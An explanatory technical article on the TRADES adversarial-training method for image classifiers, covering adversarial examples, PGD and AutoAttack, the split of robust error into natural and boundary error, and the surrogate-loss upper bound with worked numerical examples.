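# TRADES: splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error

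## Adversarial examples and robust training up to 2018

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) is a method for training image classifiers to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. An image classifier is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. Training a classifier to resist these small changes usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. In TRADES, the person training the network adjusts a single number, beta, to choose how much of that accuracy to give up.

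### Adversarial examples and the epsilon-ball

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. The altered pictures, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise did much less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about half the digits still got the right label under noise so heavy that a person could barely read them. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they had been made for, with the share ranging from 2% to 87% between pairs of MNIST models.

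In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to an input can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight of average size *m* and sums the results. Shifting every input by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by ε·*m*·*n*. A picture has thousands of pixels, so individually unnoticeable shifts add up to a large change in the output. This argument led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs little computation and shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's loss. On MNIST, it raised one network's error to 89.4%.

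Claims about robustness need a limit on what the attacker may do. The usual one is the epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input *x*:

$$B(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The symbol with the subscript ∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, though some work uses ordinary straight-line distance instead. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, this means that no CIFAR-10 pixel value may change by more than 8. Researchers chose these limits so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Robustness inside the ball is a limited requirement, since a slightly rotated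 or recoloured photograph can lie well outside it.

A threat model states this limit and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, or must build adversarial examples on another network and hope they transfer.

Write *c(x)* for the label that the classifier gives to *x*, and let *X* be a randomly drawn picture with true label *Y*. The natural error and the robust error are

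$$R_{\text{nat}}=\Pr[c(X)\neq Y],\qquad R_{\text{rob}}=\Pr[\text{some } X'\in B(X,\epsilon)\text{ has } c(X')\neq Y].$$

Natural accuracy is one minus the natural error, and robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. Every picture lies in its own epsilon-ball, so the robust error can never be smaller than the natural error. Zhang and colleagues named the difference the boundary error. Natural error is easy to estimate on test pictures, but robust error is hard to compute because the ball contains far too many points to check. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and probably none exists) even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might have fooled the network on more of them, so the measured robust accuracy is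 at least as high as the true value.

### Probabilities and losses

A classification network ends in one raw score per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z₁* to *z_K* into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

The network's label is the class with the largest *p*.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers some number. The goal is to reduce the fraction of mistakes, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), but this fraction gives no direction for the steps. If the probability of the true class rises from 30% to 35% while another class stays at 50%, the network has improved, but its prediction is still wrong and the 0-1 loss is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues add that minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general, even at ε = 0. Training therefore uses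 a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the 0-1 loss.

The standard surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class *y*:

$$\text{CE}=-\log p_y.$$

With natural logarithms it is 0.11 when the true class gets 90% and 0.51 when it gets 60%. A relative of it compares two whole lists of probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of *q* from *p* is

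$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

and it measures how badly *q* serves as a substitute for *p*: zero if the two are identical, larger the more they differ. Order matters. For *p* = (0.9, 0.1) and *q* = (0.6, 0.4) the divergence is 0.23, and with the two swapped it is 0.31. Cross-entropy is the special case in which *p* puts all its weight on the true label. KL divergence needs no label at all, though, and so it can compare a network's output on a clean picture with its output on an altered copy. TRADES relies on that.

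### PGD and the min-max objective

FGSM takes one big step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ones and corrects its position after each:

1. Start from a random point in the epsilon-ball around *x*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the loss go up.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
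4. Project back into the ball: reset any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, *k* times in all.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, *L* for the loss and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues write FGSM with a superscript *k* for the same procedure.

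Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attack into training. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum describes the attacker, who looks for the point in the ball with the highest loss, and the outer minimum describes the person training the network, who wants the loss to be small even there. If the inner problem were solved exactly and the loss were near zero for every picture, no allowed attack could succeed. In practice, PGD solves it approximately. For each batch, the procedure runs PGD against the current network and updates the weights on only the perturbed pictures, with their true labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an even mixture of clean and FGSM examples, which cut the error from 89.4% to 17.9%, but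 only against a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger ε, a network trained on FGSM examples learned to handle only those examples and had no robustness to PGD.

The inner problem has many separate local maxima, and there is no proof that PGD finds a good one. The evidence that it comes near the true maximum is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist.

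"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. It had 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% accuracy against PGD-20, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% natural accuracy. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image the same label.

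### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD follows gradients to find adversarial examples, so a defence can look strong simply because it makes the gradients uninformative. This is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient does not lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model each defence's paper had chosen.

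One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, using a step function that blocks gradients. Combined with adversarial training, it was reported to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues kept the step function when computing the network's output but used a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. Other defences drew random numbers at test time, which an attacker can counter by averaging gradients over many draws.

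Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence may be obfuscating gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail, or random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient methods find none. PGD adversarial training showed none of these signs and kept 47% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. The ninth defence, a related method, also held up, but its original claim was much weaker.

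Gradient masking can also be unintentional, and the attack's loss function may be the cause. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examines this problem for cross-entropy. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this without changing any predicted label. PGD then makes no progress, and the network appears robust. PGD's fixed step size is another weakness, because the right step size varies between models and a poor choice leaves the search stuck.

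Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy. It starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which is the gap between the true class's logit and the best rival's, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits cancels out. The version in the set aims at nine specific wrong classes in turn.
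- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Combining them helps because they fail on different models. For one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack alone left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while the full set reduced it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, three points below the reported figure, so its robustness was largely real.

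AutoAttack became the usual test because it needs no tuning. Before it, each team chose the number of steps and restarts for attacks on its own defence, and weak settings made the defence look more robust than it was. Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack for RobustBench for this reason and because it combines white-box and black-box attacks. It gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model.

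### The position in late 2018

By the end of 2018, PGD adversarial training was the defence that had survived serious attack, but it required much more computation than standard training. Seven search steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, it also lowered natural accuracy by about eight points.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some data, a classifier cannot be robust without losing accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In their example, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The input has one strong feature, which equals *y* with probability 0.95 and −*y* otherwise, and *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature barely predicts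 the label, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the label correctly more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, or 2η, against the label, the mean of that average becomes −0.03*y*, and the same classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attacker.

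No classifier can avoid this conflict between natural and robust accuracy. Without an attacker, an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 arises only when the strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier has to answer −1. But an attacker can produce the same kind of input from any +1 case whose strong feature is right, which is 95% of them, and there −1 is a mistake. The ratio of 95 to 5 gives the theorem that a classifier with natural error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% natural accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. More training data does not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution.

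The example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it doesn't show whether they do for photographs, because Tsipras and colleagues built their data so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. Their results on real data are consistent with the example but don't settle the question. On MNIST, adversarial training improved natural accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many, and the drop grew with ε. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported a related pattern across 18 ImageNet models, in which more accurate models were generally less robust.

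The min-max objective contains only the loss on perturbed images, so it has no term for controlling the trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness. Mixing clean images into the batches was an old idea, but Tsipras and colleagues still saw natural accuracy fall when they did so. Adversarial logit pairing, proposed in 2018, came closer to an explicit control by penalising the gap between a network's logits on a clean image and on its perturbed copy. Within PGD adversarial training, the obvious way to preserve natural accuracy was to reduce ε, but that meant training against a weaker attacker.

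## The 2019 identity: robust error equals natural error plus boundary error

A network gets some pictures wrong before anyone touches them, and gets others right until an attacker moves them slightly. Zhang and colleagues counted the two groups separately. Their boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that have a point with a different label somewhere in their epsilon-ball:

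$$R_{\text{bdy}}=\Pr[c(X)=Y\text{ and some }X'\in B(X,\epsilon)\text{ has }c(X')\neq c(X)].$$

Boundary error is named after the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's label changes. If the classifier assigns two different labels within the ball around an input, the boundary runs through that ball.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the definition for two classes, with a true label *y* of +1 or −1 and a network that outputs a single score *f(x)*. The sign of the score is the predicted label, so the classifier is right when *f(x)·y* is positive. An input *x* counts as near the boundary if some *x′* in its ball makes *f(x)·f(x′)* zero or negative. The product is negative whenever the two scores have opposite signs, so the test also works for a score that jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero.

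### The proof

The identity is

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Take any input that counts towards the robust error, which means that its ball contains a point with a wrong label.

- If the classifier gets the input itself wrong, the input is already such a point, because it lies in its own ball. These inputs make up the natural error.
- If the classifier gets the input right, the wrong label elsewhere in the ball differs from the label at the input. These inputs make up the boundary error.

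Every robust error falls into exactly one of these groups, so the two shares add up to the robust error.

The argument holds for any number of classes. Suppose a classifier with ten classes labels a picture of a cat correctly. The picture counts towards the boundary error whether the classifier labels a nearby point "dog" or "truck", since both are wrong. If the classifier mislabels the cat, the picture already counts towards the natural error, even if a nearby point has the right label. The proof also does not depend on the shape of the ball, the distribution of the data or the training method. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) applies the same split to search engines, where a natural error is a document in the wrong position for a query.

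In practice the boundary error is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, tested against PGD-20, it was 87.3% − 45.8% = 41.5%, about three quarters of the robust error. A weak attack makes this figure too small.

### Ten inputs and two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers label the same ten inputs. Classifier A gets one wrong, and four of the nine it gets right lie near its decision boundary. Classifier B gets two wrong, and only one of the eight it gets right lies near its boundary.

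| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Classifier B | 20% | 10% | 30% |

B is less accurate on unmodified inputs but more robust. Which is preferable depends on how likely an attack is, and Zhang and colleagues suggested expressing this preference by weighting one of the terms. If the boundary error gets weight *w*, A scores 10 + 40*w* and B scores 20 + 10*w*, so A is better when *w* is below one third. When *w* is 1, the score equals the robust error.

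The boundary error has to leave out misclassified inputs, or the sum would count some inputs twice. Suppose the one input A gets wrong also lies near A's boundary. Then five of the ten inputs are near the boundary, and adding this 50% to the 10% natural error gives 60%, although only five inputs can be misclassified.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), a different group from the one that developed TRADES, use the looser count in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They work with the probability that an input lies near the boundary, whether or not the classifier gets it right. This probability depends only on the classifier and on where inputs fall, so computing it requires no labels. With this probability in place of the boundary error, the identity is no longer exact. For two classes, they prove that the excess robust error (the robust error minus the lowest natural error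 that any classifier could reach) is at most the excess natural error plus this probability, and at least half of that sum. The 2019 upper bound also drops the condition that the input be correctly classified, which is why the penalty in TRADES needs no label.

### The boundary as a perimeter

For two classes, the boundary error also has a geometric form. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) describe a classifier by the region *A* of inputs that it labels 1. They draw a strip of width ε on each side of the region's edge. They count an input in the strip inside *A* only if its true label is 1, and an input in the strip outside only if its true label is 0. These are the correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary, so their total probability is the boundary error.

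Dividing this probability by ε gives a kind of perimeter of *A*, with more weight on parts of the boundary where data is dense. The robust error is then the natural error plus ε times the perimeter. A classifier with a long, winding boundary may fit the data better, but an attacker can change its prediction on more inputs. Bungert and colleagues define the attack with a ball that excludes its outer surface, which simplifies their proofs. They use this form of the identity to prove, under some technical conditions, that a classifier with the lowest possible robust error exists.

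### The alternating-interval example

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict between the two errors with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true label alternates between negative and positive on intervals of length ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

They compared two classifiers. The Bayes classifier gives every input its more likely true label, so by definition it has the lowest possible natural error. Here it follows the alternating pattern and is never wrong. But every input except the two endpoints of the line, which have probability zero, is less than 0.1 from a neighbouring interval, so an attacker can push it to a point with the other label. The always-positive classifier is wrong on half of the line, but an attacker can't change its answer because it ignores the input.

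| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-positive classifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below one half in this example. Each input in a negative interval can be paired with the positive input 0.1 further along. The balls around them overlap, and a classifier gives any point in the overlap only one label, which is wrong for one of the two inputs. So at least one input in every pair counts as a robust error.

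The example has an odd feature. When an attacker pushes an input into the next interval, the true label changes too, and the Bayes classifier labels the new point correctly. It has a robust error of 1 only because the definition compares its answer with the label of the original input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three definitions that researchers had been using, often without saying which:

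- The classifier's answer at the perturbed point differs from the true label of the original input. This is the robust error used here.
- The answer at the perturbed point differs from the classifier's own answer at the original input. The Bayes classifier again has an error of 1, but the always-positive classifier has 0.
- The answer at the perturbed point differs from the true label of that point. The Bayes classifier now has an error of 0 and the always-positive classifier an error of 1, because every ball contains a negative point.

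Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the prediction with the true label at the perturbed point, since only that guarantees a real mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives the practical objection that labels for perturbed points are usually not available. If the true label stays the same throughout the ball, comparing with the original label gives the same result. This is a reasonable assumption for photographs at the usual ε, but it is false everywhere in the interval example. The example is therefore a poor model of an attack on photographs, even though its arithmetic is correct.

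### What the identity does not show

The identity holds for every classifier, but it does not imply that lowering one term must raise the other. For the ten inputs, it allows a third classifier with a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 10%, which would have a lower robust error than both A and B and match A on accuracy. Any conflict between the two terms has to come from the data and the size of the ball.

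In the interval example, it comes from making ε as wide as the intervals. If the intervals stay 0.1 wide but the attacker can move an input by at most δ, the Bayes classifier is vulnerable only within δ on either side of the nine borders between intervals, so its boundary error is 18δ. At δ = 0.01 this is 18%, which is also its robust error because its natural error is zero. The always-positive classifier still has 50% natural error and 50% robust error, so the Bayes classifier is now better on both measures.

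No classifier has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier for δ up to 0.025, a quarter of the interval length. The pairing argument also shows this. Two inputs that lie 2δ apart on opposite sides of a border have a midpoint that belongs to both balls, so at least one of the two inputs must count as an error. These pairs fill a strip of width 2δ on each side of every border, and the strips do not overlap as long as 4δ is at most 0.1. Each border then adds at least 2δ to any classifier's robust error, and exactly 2δ to the Bayes classifier's. The conflict returns with larger balls. At δ = 0.03, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 54%, against 50% for the always-positive classifier.

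Zhang, Peng and Yang use the same choice in their proofs and call it "erase-or-retain". Where the more likely label flips back and forth, a classifier can ignore the flips and make ordinary mistakes, or follow them and leave inputs near its boundary. Which option gives the lower robust error depends on how wide the flipping regions are compared with how far the attacker can move an input.

Both errors can be zero if the classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier with no robust errors at radius *r* exists whenever any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. The classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class. An attacker who moves an input by at most *r* leaves it within *r* of its own class and at least *r* from every other class, so the label does not change. After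 2019, researchers began to study empirically whether classes of real photographs are that far apart.

A different condition applies to spatial transformations of an image. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) proves that robust training does not reduce natural accuracy if the label probabilities are the same for every member of a set of transformed images. The interval example violates this condition as badly as possible, since each ball contains both certainly negative and certainly positive inputs.

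The identity does put a ceiling on the conflict. Let *c\** be the classifier with the lowest natural error, let *b* be its boundary error, and let *c_r* be the classifier with the lowest robust error. Then

$$R_{\text{nat}}(c_r)\le R_{\text{rob}}(c_r)\le R_{\text{rob}}(c^*)=R_{\text{nat}}(c^*)+b.$$

The first step holds because robust error is never smaller than natural error, the next because *c_r* has the lowest robust error, and the last is the identity. The most robust classifier's natural accuracy is therefore at most *b* lower than the best possible. This gap is small if the most accurate classifier has few inputs near its boundary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove a version of this in which *b* also includes misclassified inputs near the boundary. They also show that the guarantee can fail when the radius is slightly beyond the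 permitted range. For some data with cleanly separated classes, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one then disagree on half of all inputs.

Proving that a conflict is unavoidable requires assumptions about the data. Tsipras and colleagues assumed one strong feature and many weak ones. Zhang, Peng and Yang instead assume that the probability of each label varies smoothly across the input space, though not too smoothly, and they limit how much of the data can have almost equally likely labels. They then study how fast the best learning method's errors shrink as the number of training examples *n* grows. For a range of attack radii, a method whose natural error shrinks at the best possible rate for such data cannot also achieve the best rate for robust error. In their one-dimensional example, the attack radius is 1/√*n*, and the excess robust error is larger by a factor of order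 *n*^(1/24). Ignoring constants, that factor is about 1.8 at a million training examples. Both errors still go to zero as *n* grows.

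## The 2019 upper bound and what its tightness means

Training cannot minimise natural error or boundary error directly, because both are counts of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a differentiable upper bound on the robust error that training could minimise instead. Their proof covers two classes, with the label *y* and the single score *f(x)* from their definition of the boundary error. It relies on a theory of surrogate losses that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe published in 2006.

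### Classification calibration and the ψ-transform

The losses in this theory depend only on the margin α = f(x)·y, which is positive when the classifier is right. The hinge loss, φ(α) = max{1 − α, 0}, is 0 for margins of 1 or more, 1 at a margin of 0, and 3 at a margin of −2.

Suppose that 80% of the inputs at some point are positive. Answering "positive" there is wrong 20% of the time and answering "negative" is wrong 80% of the time, so the worse answer adds 60 percentage points of error. To see what it adds to the loss, write η for the probability that the label is positive. A score of α has the expected loss

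$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

For the hinge loss with η = 0.8, the expected loss at a score α between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.6α. Its lowest value is 0.4, at α = 1. If the score has to be zero or negative, the lowest value is 1, at α = 0. Predicting the less likely label therefore adds at least 0.6 to the expected loss, and it adds exactly 0.6 to the error.

Let *H(η)* be the lowest expected loss over all scores, and *H⁻(η)* the lowest over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. A loss is classification-calibrated if *H⁻(η)* is larger than *H(η)* for every η except 1/2, where neither answer is better. Some plausible losses fail this test. For example, max{−α, 0} is 0 whenever the classifier is right, but it is also 0 at a score of 0, so a network that outputs 0 everywhere would minimize it without learning anything.

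Calibration guarantees only that the worse answer has a higher surrogate loss, and the ψ-transform measures how much higher. If the worse answer adds θ to the error, then η is (1 + θ)/2 or (1 − θ)/2, and the extra loss is at least *H⁻* − *H* at that η. ψ is the largest convex function of θ that never exceeds this difference. For the hinge loss the difference is θ, which is already convex, so ψ(θ) = θ.

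The ψ-transform connects the two averages that matter. Write *R*_φ(f) for the expected loss of *f*, and mark with a star the lowest value that any function can reach. Then

$$\psi\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\big)\le R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi .$$

If *f* gives the worse answer on an input, the extra error is θ and the extra loss is at least ψ(θ). If it gives the better answer, the extra error is 0 and the extra loss is at least 0. The inequality still holds after averaging over inputs because ψ is convex (Jensen's inequality).

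Zhang and colleagues list four calibrated losses. The last column, calculated from their formulas, shows the largest possible excess natural error when the loss is 0.01 above its minimum.

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Excess error at excess loss 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max{1 − α, 0} | θ | 1% |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 1% |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14% |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) | 12% |

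The logistic loss is two-class cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms. Its guarantee is much weaker than the hinge loss's because ψ(θ) is roughly proportional to θ² for small θ, so the error can shrink as slowly as the square root of the loss. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) recounts a proof that convex losses with some curvature and a bounded slope can do no better than this square-root rate.

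### The upper bound, line by line

Theorem 3.1 of the 2019 paper is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{X'\in B(X,\epsilon)}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(X)f(X')}{\lambda}\right).$$

It holds for every data distribution, every function *f* and every positive number λ, provided that φ is calibrated, never negative, and at least 1 at zero. The left side is the excess robust error. On the right, the expression with ψ⁻¹ limits the natural error, and the average of the maxima is a penalty that limits the boundary error. The proof takes five steps:

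1. *R*_rob(f) − *R\**_nat = (*R*_nat(f) − *R\**_nat) + *R*_bdy(f). This is the identity, so nothing is lost.
2. The excess natural error is at most ψ⁻¹(*R*_φ(f) − *R\**_φ). This step loosens the bound, because a surrogate loss can be positive for correct answers. A positive input with a score of 0.5 has a hinge loss of 0.5 and no error.
3. *R*_bdy(f) ≤ Pr[*X* lies near the boundary]. This step drops the condition that the input be correctly classified, so misclassified inputs near the boundary count twice, but the expression no longer needs the label.
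4. An input lies near the boundary exactly when some *X′* in its ball makes *f(X)f(X′)* zero or negative. Dividing the product by λ does not change its sign, so this step loses nothing.
5. The indicator of this event (1 if it happens, 0 if not) is at most max φ(*f(X)f(X′)*/λ). This step loosens the bound again, often by a lot, because φ can be far above 1 for inputs that cross the boundary and above 0 for those that do not.

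The last step requires φ to be at least 1 at every zero or negative argument. The theorem's condition, φ(0) ≥ 1, guarantees this only if the loss never increases as the margin grows, which is true of all four losses in the table. That condition is also why the logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm. With a natural logarithm, its value at zero would be 0.69, too small for the proof.

The label-free count loosens the bound most where labels are noisy. An input near the boundary is a robust error whichever label it has. If both labels are equally likely, even the best classifier gets the input wrong half the time, so the input adds only 1/2 to the left side of the theorem but at least 1 to the right side.

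### How λ changes the penalty

λ rescales the product of the two scores before the loss applies. Take the hinge loss and two inputs. One is safe: the score is 0.5 both at the input and at the worst point in its ball. The other crosses the boundary, with a score of 2 at the input and −0.5 at the worst point. The products are 0.25 and −1.

| | Penalty at λ = 1 | Penalty at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe input (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.75 | 0 |
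| Crossing input (2 and −0.5) | 2 | 5 |

At λ = 1, the safe input has a substantial penalty because its scores are small. Training on this penalty would push the scores up even though no attack succeeds. At λ = 0.25, the safe input has no penalty and the crossing input has a larger one than before. As λ shrinks towards zero, the penalty falls to 0 for any safe input with nonzero scores throughout its ball, and grows without limit for a crossing input with a strictly negative product. As λ grows, both penalties approach 1, so the difference between them vanishes. Doubling every score has the same effect on the penalty as dividing λ by four.

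For this pair, half the inputs lie near the boundary, so a perfect penalty would average 0.5. The hinge penalty averages 2.5 at λ = 0.25 and 1.375 at λ = 1, and it approaches 1 from above as λ goes to infinity. An error rate can't exceed 1, so no choice of λ gives a useful bound here.

λ also determines which classifier training on the bound would favour. Zhang and colleagues note that in the alternating-interval example, the sum of the natural loss and the penalty leads to the always-positive classifier as λ goes to 0 and to the Bayes classifier as λ goes to infinity. The hinge loss shows this in numbers. At λ = 1, an always-positive classifier with a score of 1 has a natural loss of 1 and no penalty. The Bayes classifier with scores of +1 and −1 has no natural loss but a penalty of 2. At λ = 4, the Bayes classifier's sum falls to 1.25, and no constant positive score gets below 1.5. The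 sum now favours the classifier with a robust error of 100% over the one with 50%. The theorem still holds for both, but a lower upper bound does not imply a lower robust error.

### What "tightest" means

The abstract of the 2019 paper describes the bound as the tightest possible one that holds uniformly over all distributions and all classifiers. The support for this is Theorem 3.2, which adds the condition that φ goes to 0 for large margins. For any θ between 0 and 1 and any tiny number ξ, it provides a distribution, a function *f* and a value of λ for which the excess robust error is exactly θ and

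$$\psi(\theta-P)\;\le\;R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\;\le\;\psi(\theta-P)+\xi,$$

where *P* is the penalty. The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one is new: in this constructed case, the excess loss is at most ξ above the smallest value that Theorem 3.1 allows.

The construction in the paper's appendix places all inputs on two points. At both, the positive label is at least as likely as the negative one, so the best classifier always answers "positive". The function *f* is negative everywhere, with scores that make the loss as small as possible given that sign. Since *f* never changes sign, it has no decision boundary and its boundary error is zero. The product *f(X)f(X′)* is always positive, so the penalty goes to 0 as λ does. The proof needs two points because ψ can lie below the difference *H⁻* − *H*, and a mixture of two label probabilities closes that gap.

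With the hinge loss, the bound can be nearly tight even when every input has the same label probability. Suppose each input has an 80% chance of being positive and *f* is −0.01 everywhere. The classifier is wrong 80% of the time with or without an attacker, and the lowest possible natural error is 20%, so the left side of Theorem 3.1 is 0.6. The expected loss is 1.006 and its minimum is 0.4, so the excess loss is 0.606. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty is zero, so the bound is 0.606. Scores closer to zero, with λ reduced to keep the penalty at zero, would shrink the gap further.

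The bound is therefore tight for a classifier that no attacker can affect and that is wrong four times out of five. This example proves that no smaller function can replace ψ⁻¹ for all distributions, a result about the natural error alone. It does not prove that the penalty is as small as possible, because the penalty and the boundary error are both zero in the example.

Capping the hinge loss at 1 gives a smaller penalty, with a loss of exactly 1 for every crossing input. The last step of the proof still holds, and at λ = 0.25 the two inputs above have losses of 0 and 1, which is the correct count. But a tighter bound does not by itself make a loss useful for training, because the capped loss is flat for crossing inputs and its gradient does not help to correct them. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), describes the extreme case, in which the 0-1 loss is its own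 surrogate. This gives the tightest bound, but minimising the 0-1 loss is computationally intractable.

### The check on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap on real data. They trained a small convolutional network to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST, using the hinge loss and ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Ordinary training reached zero natural error and zero loss on the test images, so they took both minima to be zero. They estimated the maximum in the penalty with PGD-20. The table gives their robust errors and gaps, which add up to the bound.

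| λ | Robust error | Gap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 0.67 points | 1.24% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 0.59 points | 1.18% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 0.68 points | 1.31% |
| 5 | 0.66% | 0.59 points | 1.25% |

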